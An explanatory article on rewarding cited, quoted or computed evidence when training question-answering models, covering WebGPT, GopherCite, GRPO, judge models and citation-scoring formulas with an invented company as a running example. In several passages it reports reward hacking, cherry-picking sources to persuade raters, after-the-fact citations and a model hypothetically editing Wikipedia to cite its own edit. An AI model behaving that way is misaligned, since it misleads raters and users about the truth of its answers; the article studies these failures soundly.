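# Rewarding cited or computed evidence when training question-answering models

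## What makes an answer checkable, and how can training reward it?

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue a piece of writing with likely words. To make a model answer questions, developers usually train it further by scoring its answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Part of the score can be an *evidence reward*, which depends on material that the model offers with its answer and that a person or another program can check: a quotation, a citation, a calculation, or the record of a database lookup. An *answer-only reward* depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference answer prepared beforehand.

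Halden Foods, an invented company, had revenue of $480 million in the 2024 financial year and $540 million in 2025. If a model is asked how much revenue grew in 2025, the right answer is 12.5 per cent. The model could give that answer in at least four ways.

When a question asks for a figure that must be calculated from an annual report, a model could give only the figure. A checker who has the right answer on file can compare the two, but any other checker must find the report, find the line and do the division, in effect answering the question again.

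The model could support its answer with a sentence from page 41 of the annual report: "Revenue rose 12.5% to $540 million." A program can confirm that the sentence appears word for word in the document. A reader can confirm in under a minute that the report is Halden's, that it covers the right year, and that the sentence is enough to establish the figure. The quotation doesn't show whether the company's accounts are correct.

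The model could supply a short program that reads a table of Halden's annual revenue, subtracts 480 from 540 and divides by 480. Anyone can rerun the program, but a rerun only confirms that these steps on this table produce this number. A program that mistakenly divides by 540 also runs without error and returns 11.1 per cent. To catch the mistake, the checker has to compare the formula and its inputs with the question.

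The model could also query a financial database for Halden's revenue in 2024 and 2025. The software that runs the query logs the request and the values returned. The model does not write this log, so it cannot invent the values in it. If the database is *trusted data*, meaning a fixed collection whose contents everyone accepts as correct for the task, the checker can repeat the query and accept the two revenues. The query may still be wrong, for example if it fetches a subsidiary's revenue or another year's. Somebody also has to check the division that turns the two revenues into a growth rate.

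### How the training works

A question-answering model can draw on what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output), and on text in its input. In *retrieval*, a search system finds documents that look relevant, and software adds them to the input before the model writes its answer. GopherCite, the system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), forwards the user's question to Google Search. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) instead gave a model a text-based browser, so that the model chose its own searches and extracted its own passages. Retrieval gives the model real text to cite but does not force the model to use it.

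*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as a loop that samples multiple answers to multiple questions, adjusts the model's parameters towards the answers that scored well, and repeats with the same questions. The method needs only a score, not a perfect answer for the model to imitate, so much depends on where the score comes from.

One source is human preference. People look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, then learns to assign each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a single number $r(x,y)$, such that the gap between two numbers predicts the choice:

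$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than another should be preferred about 73 per cent of the time. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new answers without further human ratings. However, it only approximates what the raters liked, and hard training against it can raise the score while the answers get worse, a failure known as *reward hacking*. Developers therefore often subtract from the reward a penalty for drift, equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the model's current behaviour and its behaviour at the start. The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

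The other source is a program. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, for training that keeps this objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. In one of Lambert's examples, the model must add all the primes below 20. A simple text pattern extracts the final number from the response, and 77 earns a reward of 1 while anything else earns 0. For computer code, the function tests the model's program against known inputs and outputs. Lambert, who worked on Tulu 3, recounts that the method was originally going to be called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". He explains that the two ideas differ slightly because a test can pass a correct program that nobody had written down in advance. Quotations can also be checked without a reference answer, since a string search can confirm that a passage is in a document.

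Most verifiable rewards depend only on the final result. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026), which deals with models that call tools while they reason, describes this signal as very sparse and poor at constraining the intermediate steps and tool calls. In the Halden case, an answer-only reward gives a lucky guess of 12.5 per cent the same reward as a careful database query.

Something must still turn scores into changes in the model. A common choice is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which comes from the DeepSeekMath project. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer $i$ receives an *advantage* computed from the group's rewards:

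$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above its group's mean, which gives it a positive advantage, and less likely if it scores below. Suppose the model writes four answers about Halden, and one earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25, so the rewarded answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. These values come from dividing by four when calculating the standard deviation. Dividing by three gives +1.5 and −0.5, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, group size and the diversity of the rewards among the things that affect the estimate. Comparing answers within a group saves memory because it replaces the separate value network that older methods train to predict how well an answer will do.

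If every answer in a GRPO group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *RePO* (2025) describes this limitation for tasks that are too easy or too hard. So when all four answers are 12.5 per cent, a reward based only on the answer cannot favour the one that cites the right page. Adding a reward for evidence gives the model a difference to learn from, but advantages are relative, so a poor citation is still reinforced when the others in its group are worse. Standard GRPO also gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so an invented page number in an otherwise good answer can become more likely along with the good parts.

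### Four properties that come apart

All but the shortest answers make several *claims*, statements that can each be true or false on their own. When a claim carries a citation, at least four things can go right or wrong. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) draw most of the relevant distinctions in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

*The claim is true.* This depends on how much Halden's revenue actually grew. If it grew by 12.5 per cent but a newspaper misprints the figure as 15.2 per cent, a model that quotes the newspaper exactly makes a false claim with an accurate citation.

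*The source exists.* A model makes a *fabricated citation* if it cites Halden's "Interim Report, March 2025" when the company published no such report. Wallat and colleagues note that models without retrieval, including early versions of ChatGPT, commonly produced broken links and made-up titles and authors. They consider such references relatively easy to spot, since looking them up shows that they don't exist.

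*The source supports the claim.* A claim is *supported* when the cited material is enough to establish it. Halden's annual report does contain the sentence about "a year of strong growth", but that sentence doesn't establish the figure of 12.5 per cent. The raters who judged GopherCite applied a similar standard. The evidence had to convince them, without any extra information, that the whole answer was true. A citation can also fail by attributing a claim from one document to another.

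A citation is *faithful* if the model relied on the cited material when it wrote the claim. If the model wrote the claim first and then attached a source that played no part in it, the citation is a *post-rationalization*. Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers Berlin, and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already had the answer in its parameters and then looked for a document that agreed. The printed answer is identical in both cases. Post-rationalization can also produce visible errors, as when the model cites a second document that mentions Berlin only for its nightlife.

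Wallat and colleagues call a citation "faithful" only if the source both supports the claim and influenced it. A model can rely on a document and still misread it, so separating support from use makes it easier to see what a particular reward encourages.

Rewarding one of these properties does not ensure the others. If training rewards only true answers, a model can earn the reward by guessing correctly and inventing references. If it rewards only references that exist, the model can cite any real document. Rewarding support still allows false claims drawn from bad sources. Menick and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that "not all claims supported by evidence are true." They also state that their method does not try to guarantee that the quoted evidence is the reason the model gave its answer.

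Support and existence have one logical link, which is that a document that does not exist cannot support anything. A checker that reads only the model's output can still miss an invented source, because an invented quotation can fit its claim perfectly. Either the checker has to compare the quotation with the document itself, or the system has to prevent the model from inventing quotations. GopherCite prevents this by restricting the model, while it is quoting, to exact text from the retrieved pages.

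### Why reward evidence at all

The main argument for rewarding cited evidence is that checking a claim against a source takes less work than researching it. Nakano and colleagues wanted human labelers to judge the factual accuracy of paragraph-length answers. Without references, each labeler would have faced a "difficult and subjective process of independent research", which often takes expertise even with a search engine. With references, the labeler can instead judge how well the given sources support a claim. Nakano and colleagues expect these judgments to be more accurate and less noisy. They expect less noise because it is easier to write an unambiguous procedure for judging support than for judging truth, and labelers who follow the same procedure agree more often. Readers of the finished system can also check the references themselves. Menick and colleagues reduce this work further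 by asking for a specific quotation instead of a link to a whole page, so the rater doesn't have to search the page.

Graders and users can judge answers that they could not have produced, though how far this goes is partly an empirical question. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested this in difficult mathematics by having three models each check their own solutions step by step. Measured against human annotations, each model consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when writing the solution. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a checker could match the solution's score by marking every step correct and, where most steps are wrong, beat it by marking every step incorrect. The result also covers only mathematical steps, and a reading of a company filing may be easier or harder to check.

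A related idea is to limit what the checker has to decide. When people can no longer assess a whole answer, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) has them judge only narrow, specific claims. An answer stands if no adversary can produce a verified "witness" of failure within a fixed budget. Evidence rewards instead train the model to produce a witness in favour of its own answer. This makes checking easier, but nobody is looking for passages that count against the answer.

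Nakano and colleagues write that their procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that labelers will find convincing, whether or not these reflect a fair assessment of the evidence. They suggest debate, in which models search for evidence on both sides, as a possible remedy. They also worry that citations make answers look more authoritative and so encourage users to rely on them too much. Checking takes less work partly because the labeler judges whether a page supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The first judgment can stand in for the second only to the extent that the sources are reliable and fairly selected.

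A general version of this idea, called "witness or wager", requires a model to show checkable evidence, such as outside citations, code or intermediate steps. Where proof is not available, the model must give a reasoned probability along with whatever evidence it can show, and the reward always ranks verifiable evidence above a bare probability. The proposal includes an inequality that is meant to show when openness is the better strategy, $Pq > R - C_w$, where $P$ is the penalty for deception, $q$ the chance that a check catches it, $R$ the reward for an answer that hides its reasoning, and $C_w$ the burden of supplying the evidence. The sign of the last term looks wrong, since it makes openness easier to sustain as evidence gets harder to supply. If open and hidden answers would earn the same $R$, a hidden deceptive answer is worth $R - Pq$ on average and an open one $R - C_w$, so openness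 is better when $Pq > C_w$.

"Witness or wager" proposes a method but reports no experiment. The wager part is also unfinished, because the probability is a fallback and explicitly not a target of the reward. A model could therefore assign 60 per cent to every claim it could not source, and the reward would not penalize it if far fewer than 60 per cent were true.

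## How did human ratings first teach models to quote sources?

In 2021 OpenAI trained WebGPT, a language model that researches a question on the web and supports its answer with quotations. In March 2022 DeepMind presented GopherCite, which supports each answer with a single exact quotation. Both labs paid people to compare answers and based the reward on their choices. Developers have since automated much of this work. The models underlying WebGPT and GopherCite, GPT-3 and Gopher, are long out of date, so the two systems' scores are now more useful for comparing training methods than for judging what language models can do.

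### A browser made of text

GPT-3 could only read and write text, so Nakano and colleagues built a text-based browser for it. At each step the model received a written summary of the question, the visible part of the current page and its own earlier actions. It replied with one command, such as a Bing search, a click on a link or a scroll down the page. The model had no memory of earlier steps beyond this summary.

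To quote a passage, WebGPT wrote "Quote:" followed by the text. The software saved the text as a reference only if it matched text on the current page, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing, so the model could not add an invented passage to its references. When the model stopped browsing or reached a limit, it received the question and the saved passages and wrote its answer. It could still fill gaps with information from its original training.

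GPT-3 had not been trained to use these commands, so people had to demonstrate them. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Contractors recorded 6,209 demonstrations in a graphical version of the browser, which took about 15 minutes each. They also made 21,548 comparisons between two answers to the same question, which took about 10 minutes each. In total, this was more than 5,000 hours of work. Only 56 contractors took part, and five of them produced around half of the data, so WebGPT learned the preferences of a rather small group.

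The comparisons were slow because labelers had to rate how trustworthy each source was and mark how well the references supported each claim. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Labelers were supposed to give unsupported information more weight in their overall verdict than anything else, including whether the answer dealt with the question. But the reward model learned only from that verdict, reduced to better, worse or equally good. Nakano and colleagues tried adding some of the more detailed annotations, but these did not significantly improve the reward model's accuracy. Two labelers agreed on the verdict only 73 per cent of the time.

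### Imitation, reinforcement learning and selection

Nakano and colleagues first trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrators' commands. They then trained a copy of the imitation model as a reward model, using about 16,000 of the comparisons, and tried two ways of producing answers that it scored higher.

One method was reinforcement learning. The imitation model researched new questions, and the reward model scored each finished answer. The reward was this score minus a KL penalty for drift from the original imitation model, with $\beta$ set to 0.02.

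The other was *best-of-n* selection, also called rejection sampling or reranking. The model answers the same question $n$ times, and the system keeps the answer that the reward model scores highest. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged but requires $n$ attempts at every question.

Selection worked better. Labelers preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over selection alone. Nakano and colleagues offer several possible reasons:

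- Sixty-four attempts use far more computation than one.
- Searching is unpredictable, and a model that tries many websites can judge afterwards which visits were worthwhile.
- The reward model had learned mostly from answers produced by imitation and selection, so it may have been harder to exploit by selection than by reinforcement learning.
- Reinforcement learning needs careful tuning and selection does not.

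The first reason makes the comparison uneven, because reinforcement learning adds computation only once, during training. Nakano and colleagues did find it useful when they had less computation available for each question.

Their best system used the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and chose the best of 64 answers. Labelers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time, with ties counting as half. A model that only imitates people would not be expected to pass 50 per cent, so the result suggests that the system learned something from the comparisons that it had not learned from the demonstrations.

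Raters preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time. For this test, Nakano and colleagues removed the citations and hired new contractors, who received only brief instructions. The 69 per cent therefore measures how much people liked the text without its evidence. They consider the comparison with the demonstrators' answers more meaningful, partly because labelers could check the facts in both answers against references.

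WebGPT also answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75 per cent of the time, and both true and informative 54 per cent of the time. An evasive reply such as "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on both measures but worse than humans. In one wrong answer, it relied on an unreliable website and told the user that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

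### How GopherCite made its quotations exact

GopherCite read long extracts from Google's results for the user's question instead of browsing. It then wrote a claim, a document title and a quotation as one string, in the form `%<claim>%(title)%[quotation]%`, so that a program could split the string and display the parts separately.

The order matters. If $x$ is the question, $c$ the retrieved documents, $a$ the claim and $e$ the quotation, the model's probability of writing both is

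$$P(a,e \mid x,c) = P(a \mid x,c)\,P(e \mid a,x,c)$$

The model settles on a claim and then looks for a quotation to go with it, whereas WebGPT collected its quotations before it answered.

Menick and colleagues used *constrained sampling* to make the quotations exact. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one. GopherCite could pick any token while writing its claim, but once it opened a quotation, the software blocked every token that would produce a sequence not found in the retrieved documents. If Halden's report contains "Revenue rose 12.5% to $540 million" and the model has quoted "Revenue rose", it can continue with 12.5 but not with a made-up number. It could still continue with 15.2 if another retrieved page said that revenue rose 15.2 per cent in an earlier year, so a quotation can be exact but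 irrelevant.

Even without the constraint, the trained model quoted perfectly about 75 per cent of the time on new questions. The constraint was still useful because it guaranteed accurate quotes the rest of the time.

The constraint was an incomplete prototype, so Menick and colleagues added a rule-based penalty to the learned reward during reinforcement learning. A program deducted 2 points if it could not parse the model's output, if the title matched none of the documents, or if the quotation was not exact. It deducted the same amount if the claim was missing, or if the quotation was missing or very short. This was an early reward for evidence that needed no human judgment, though it covered only form.

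### Two questions for the raters

People judged the rest by looking at two answers to the same question, each shown with its quotation and the title of the source. They decided whether each answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and whether the quotation supported all of it. Then they chose the answer they preferred.

Raters were instructed to assume that Wikipedia was always correct, but also to reject an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. Their judgments of support could therefore include some checking for truth, but only on matters the rater already knew about.

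Menick and colleagues screened their raters. In the first round, 100 people judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had already judged, and only the 24 who agreed with the researchers at least 85 per cent of the time stayed. The pool eventually grew to 113. This screening makes the labels more consistent, but it also ties them to the researchers' idea of a good answer.

Training then ran in a loop:

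1. The current model wrote answers and the raters judged them. In the first round there was no trained model yet, so Menick and colleagues showed the original Gopher a few worked examples and had it produce tens of thousands of candidates.
2. They trained Gopher to imitate answers that raters had marked as both plausible and supported. They stopped after only 60 steps, to keep the model's answers varied.
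3. They trained a reward model on 33,242 comparisons. It predicted which answer raters would prefer and, as a side task, whether an answer was both plausible and supported.
4. They trained the imitation model by reinforcement learning against the reward model, again with a penalty for drift.
5. They collected new ratings and started again.

The team went round this loop four times for short factual questions and twice more for questions that need an explanation.

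A program, rather than raters, built 5,817 of the comparisons from a fact-checking dataset. For example, it paired a claim with its real evidence in one answer and with random sentences in the other. The researchers checked 50 of these comparisons and agreed with 87 per cent of the automatic labels.

The reward model received the question, the claim and the quotation, but not the rest of the document. Menick and colleagues limited its input so that it had the same information as the raters. As a result, neither the raters nor the reward model could detect whether the next sentence of the source retracted the quoted statement.

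### What the ratings achieved

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on 115 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people typed into Google, and on 121 from ELI5. Both sets were selected; the ELI5 questions, for instance, all had a top Reddit answer with a link, which makes them more likely to be answerable from a source. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

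| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped when the system wrote a single answer, but selecting among several candidates helped more, as it did in WebGPT. When selection was used, the effect of adding reinforcement learning differed between the two datasets. It did worse on Natural Questions, by only about six answers out of 115, and better on ELI5, by about eleven out of 121. The advantage on ELI5 held regardless of the number of candidates.

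Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the answers less varied, which left the reward model less to choose from. They also note that this training used four times as many questions from ELI5 as from Natural Questions. As the number of ELI5 candidates grew, human raters found the answers that the reward model picked from the reinforcement-learning model less plausible, which hints at reward hacking.

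The raters seem to have paid attention to the evidence. Menick and colleagues showed them the dataset's own correct answers, and they accepted 83.5 per cent when the answers came with paragraphs chosen by human annotators, but only 3.5 per cent when the same answers came with a random sentence from the same Wikipedia article. GopherCite's 80 per cent was therefore close to the rate for human-selected evidence. But on the ELI5 questions, people preferred GopherCite's answers to human ones only 42.9 per cent of the time.

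### Declining to answer

Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite to answer every question, then separately added *abstention*, which means declining to answer when the evidence is missing or too weak. The system replaces its best candidate answer with "I don't know" if the reward model scores that answer below a fixed threshold. With a higher threshold, the system answers fewer questions but answers them better.

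When the model declined to answer the third of questions whose answers the reward model scored lowest, the share of remaining answers that were plausible and supported rose from 80 to 90 per cent on Natural Questions and from 67 to 80 per cent on ELI5. However, some of the withheld answers would have been good. The reward model's score was a better guide to which answers to withhold than the probability that the answering model had assigned to its own words.

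This result is useful because it requires almost nothing beyond the reward model. But the score predicts what raters will accept, so the threshold mostly catches answers that *look* poorly supported, and a false answer with a convincing quotation can pass.

### Where quotations fell short

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite false answers. One group of raters judged the answers together with their quotations and found 59.3 per cent plausible and supported. Another group judged the same answers without the quotations, against a list of known correct and incorrect ones, and found only 22.2 per cent true and informative, so many answers that passed the first test failed the second. The original Gopher, which was not trained to quote, scored 21.2 per cent on the second test.

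When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, citing a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such claims were not literally true but still found them supported.

Menick and colleagues trace part of the problem to the requirement to quote. Hardly any web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that has to quote a source can be pushed towards the false answer, which it can support with the slogan "Red Bull gives you wings".

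WebGPT did much better on the same dataset, though the two teams used different models and evaluation procedures. The choice of sources may explain some of the difference. Nakano and colleagues had labelers rate how trustworthy references were, and they credit their result partly to favoring reliable sources. GopherCite used whatever documents Google returned. Menick and colleagues doubt that a list of approved sources would solve the problem, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim of interest.

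In AXRP's interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), the host asked Irving, one of GopherCite's developers, how many of the answers rated plausible and supported on the ordinary test sets were correct. Irving thought false ones were quite rare but said the team had no good estimate. The headline figures of 80 and 67 per cent are therefore the shares of answers that raters approved, including an unknown number of false ones.

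A quotation can also be accurate but misleading. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites one study when several others failed to replicate it. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of selective evidence in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. They wrote skeptical, neutral and affirming versions of questions about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, and the affirming versions tended to draw more inaccurate answers. They treat this result as suggestive because they tested only 60 questions. In its summary of WebGPT, OpenAI expected such cherry-picking to increase as models became more capable, until citations were no longer enough to evaluate accuracy. Later experiments directly tested whether training on human approval teaches models to mislead raters.

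A model with live web access that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit. Nakano and colleagues thought that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behavior if it ever occurred by chance. They judged the risk from WebGPT very low because it could only send searches and follow existing links.

The interviewer on AXRP also objected that GopherCite's quotation might not explain its answer, because the training seemed to reward the model for confabulating convincing evidence after the fact. Irving replied that the model reads a retrieved document before it answers, so the developers at least know what text it had available. He said that finding out whether the quoted passage was the real reason for the answer would require interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. The team had not attempted interpretability work on GopherCite.

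### The remedies they proposed

Both teams put much of their hope in debate, in which an opposing model could produce the failed replications that the first model left out. Menick and colleagues argue that debate would also help with claims that no short passage can establish. To support the claim that no US president was an AI researcher, a model would have to list every president's occupations. In a debate, the claim would stand if the opponent could not find a counterexample. Menick and colleagues concede that a statistical claim, such as the share of Wikipedia's plant articles that contain the word "foam", would need something stronger.

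Neither WebGPT nor GopherCite included an opponent, so this remained a proposal. Irving told AXRP that starting with a single quotation was deliberate, and that later steps would add more quotations and replies that counter them with other quotations.

Other suggestions were more modest. Nakano and colleagues wanted to train on questions chosen to provoke errors. In *GopherCite*, a shorter account for general readers, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) propose letting the model ask whether the user wants an answer that is literally true or one that is true within a Red Bull advertisement.

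### From raters to judge models

All of this depended on a lot of human work. Irving told AXRP that writing good instructions for raters was a research task in itself, and that he did not expect a program to supply the reward for tasks this imprecise.

Programs now supply much of the feedback that human raters first gave. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes several methods from 2025 that use a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge receives a question, an answer and one written criterion, and replies true or false. An answer that meets the criterion earns a set number of points. A developer could use GopherCite's question of whether the quoted evidence supports the answer as such a criterion. Quote-Tuning, a later method, uses neither human raters nor a judge model, and rewards wording that a program can find in a trusted collection.

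Judge models have also replaced people in side-by-side comparisons. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), a judge with web search compared a model's answers to 999 prompts before and after reinforcement learning, and preferred the trained model's answer 508 times. People working at the pace of WebGPT's labelers would have needed more than 160 hours to make the same comparisons.

A fast judge's scores may still not be informative enough to train on. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used judge models to train two small models with GRPO and measured how often answers in the same group received identical rewards. In one illustrative group of eight, six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, so more than half of the possible pairs are tied.

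## How are citations scored automatically during training?

The simplest automatic check on a citation is whether its source exists. A program needs only a list of real sources to compare it with. For a medical reference, the list could be a catalogue of published papers. If the model searches for information while it works, the list could be the passages it retrieved.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, use a list of returned passages to train DR Tulu, a model that searches the web and scientific papers and then writes a long report. Their software gives every passage an ID, and the model cites a passage by attaching its ID to a claim. Part of the reward is the share of cited IDs that match a stored passage:

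$$R_{\text{exists}} = \frac{\text{cited IDs that match a stored passage}}{\text{all cited IDs}}$$

An answer that cites five IDs, one of which the model invented, scores 0.8. An answer with no citations scores 0, because a score of 1 would let the model avoid every penalty by never citing anything.

This check penalizes fabricated citations, which an answer-only reward does not, and it requires no judge model. But any real passage passes, even an irrelevant one. A match in a public catalogue is even weaker evidence, because a model can reproduce the title of a famous paper without having any of its text in its input. The check also needs a rule for how close a match must be, since a model can combine a real title with the wrong authors or year.

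### Matching the words

A stricter check looks for the model's exact wording in a trusted collection of text. A program can look up each short stretch of the answer in an index of the collection and report the share it finds. In 2024, Quote-Tuning used this kind of score for training. The model wrote several answers to the same question, and training made it favour the ones that quoted more.

WebGPT and GopherCite checked only the passages the model marked as quotations. An overlap score covers the whole answer. It needs no reference answer, so developers can apply it to almost any question.

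The score measures copying, so a copied sentence about the wrong year gets full marks, while an accurate paraphrase gets little or nothing. Stock phrases such as "for the financial year ended" appear in thousands of documents, so the matching stretches of text have to be long enough to make accidental matches rare.

### Checking support

String matching is not enough to tell whether a passage supports a claim, because that depends on what both mean. Developers therefore use two kinds of model. An *entailment model* predicts whether a premise establishes a hypothesis, with the cited passage as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. A judge model can make the same prediction from written instructions, which can also cover other matters, such as whether a claim needs a citation.

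These judgments are usually used to compute two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the material they cite. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that are relevant to the claim they are attached to. A model can easily raise one without raising the other. A model that makes ten claims and cites a source for only the safest one can have perfect precision, and a model that attaches every available passage to every claim can have high recall.

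Shao and colleagues combine both measures in one reward. Their software extracts the claims from an answer, together with any IDs attached to each. It then gives each claim $c$ two grades:

- The recall grade $r(c)$ is 1 if the cited passages fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. If the claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. The grade is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't.
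- The precision grade $p(c)$ is 1 if the cited passages are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not. A claim without a citation gets 1.

The score for the claim is the F1, a kind of average that stays low if either grade is low:

$$f(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c)+p(c)}$$

It is 0 when both grades are 0. The full citation reward combines the mean F1 over all claims with the existence check:

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6 \times \text{mean}\,f(c) + 0.4 \times R_{\text{exists}}$$

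Suppose a model makes four claims in answer to a question about Halden Foods. It cites one passage for each of the first two claims and none for the other two.

| Claim | Judge's finding | $r$ | $p$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose 12.5 per cent in 2025. | Fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The growth came from higher prices and new shops. | Partly supported: the passage mentions only prices | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
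| Halden's largest rival grew more slowly. | No citation, but needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Revenue is the money a company earns from sales. | No citation, and needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean F1 is 0.67. Both cited IDs exist, so $R_{\text{exists}}$ is 1 and the reward is $0.6 \times 0.67 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.80$.

Three of these claims need a citation and the cited material fully supports only one, so strict citation recall is one third. Citation precision is 100 per cent because both citations are relevant to their claims. The reward is higher than one would expect from the strict recall because it gives half marks for partial support, full marks for the definition of revenue, and 0.4 just for citing passages that exist.

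Small changes to the answer show what the reward encourages. If the model leaves out the claim about the rival, the reward rises from 0.80 to 0.93. If it keeps the claim and invents an ID for it, the reward falls to 0.67 because only two of the three IDs exist. If it cites a real passage that has nothing to do with the rival, the reward stays at 0.80, so an irrelevant citation scores the same as a missing one.

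The reward also allows some padding. Without the definition of revenue, the answer would score 0.73, so including this obvious statement adds 0.07. Because the judge grades all the passages cited for a claim together, a useless passage can go unnoticed next to a relevant one. An answer in which every claim has a real but irrelevant citation still gets 0.4.

An answer that contains only the first claim would get a perfect 1, no matter how much of the question it left unanswered. Shao and colleagues therefore combine the citation reward with a larger reward for content. For each question, a language model reads search results and writes a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A judge model then scores the answer on each criterion. During training, the rubric model also compares DR Tulu's current answers and adds criteria that separate the good ones from the bad.

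### Separate rewards or one overall score

An answer with six good citations and one bad one gets a fairly high overall score, which does little to identify the bad citation. Rewards for individual sentences and citations can be more informative. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these rewards make a difference.

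They used LLaMA-2-7B, which was small even then and is now long out of date. The model received a question and, as a rule, five retrieved passages, and had to cite them by number. It first learned to imitate answers by ChatGPT. Three kinds of reward then applied:

- 0.2 points for each item on a list of expected facts that the answer contained, and −0.2 for each missing item;
- 0.2 points for each sentence that its cited passages supported, according to an entailment model, and −0.2 for each other sentence;
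- 0.2 points for each citation that helped to support its sentence, and −0.2 for each that didn't.

Unlike the reward for DR Tulu, this reward makes no exception for sentences that need no source. It checks citations one at a time, so citing a redundant passage lowers the score even when another passage supports the sentence.

In the version with separate rewards, the reinforcement-learning algorithm assigned each sentence's points to the last token of the sentence and each citation's points to its closing bracket. In the version with one overall reward, it assigned the sum of these points to the last token of the answer.

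Huang and colleagues also used the rewards to select training examples. The overall version wrote 16 complete answers and kept the best. The version with separate rewards chose among possible continuations after every sentence, which let it drop a badly cited sentence before writing the next one. The model then learned to imitate the selected answers. Following this training with reinforcement learning worked best overall, and the table gives the results of this combination on two of the three datasets, ASQA and ELI5. ASQA consists of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and ELI5 is the source of Reddit questions that WebGPT also used.

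| Training | ASQA: facts found | ASQA: citation recall | ASQA: citation precision | ELI5: facts found | ELI5: citation recall | ELI5: citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 35.6% | 74.8% | 68.0% | 12.0% | 49.7% | 45.7% |
| One overall reward | 37.3% | 74.9% | 69.4% | 11.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Separate rewards | 40.1% | 77.8% | 76.3% | 11.5% | 60.9% | 60.2% |

Separate rewards did better on every measure here. Part of the advantage probably comes from choosing sentence by sentence, which improves the search as well as making the reward more detailed. The gap was smaller with reinforcement learning alone, where the two versions differed only in where the reward was placed. On ELI5, separate rewards gave a citation precision of 51.1 per cent, against 49.3 per cent for the other version, but slightly lower citation recall. On the third dataset, QAMPARI, whose answers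 are lists of names, neither version changed citation quality by much.

Huang and colleagues then checked 30 answers from their best model for citation errors. Their percentages correspond to 19 errors. In 12 of these, the model misread a passage or combined several passages wrongly. In six it cited something irrelevant, and in one it mixed up the passage numbers. The model had mostly learned where to put citations but still had trouble interpreting the passages.

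### Rewarding a refusal

The systems described so far can lose points for an unsupported claim but earn nothing for saying that the sources contain no answer. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) add a reward for this in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*. Their method, Ground-GRPO, has two stages.

In the first stage, the model trains only on 300 questions that can be answered from the supplied documents. A statement earns 0.5 if it contains a reference answer. An entailment model then checks that statement's citation, which adds another 0.5 if correct and subtracts 0.5 if wrong. A correct answer with a bad citation therefore gets $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, the same as a wrong answer. Statements that contain no reference answer get nothing, so their citations don't affect the reward. The model also earns points for following the required format, and cannot earn any others unless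 it does.

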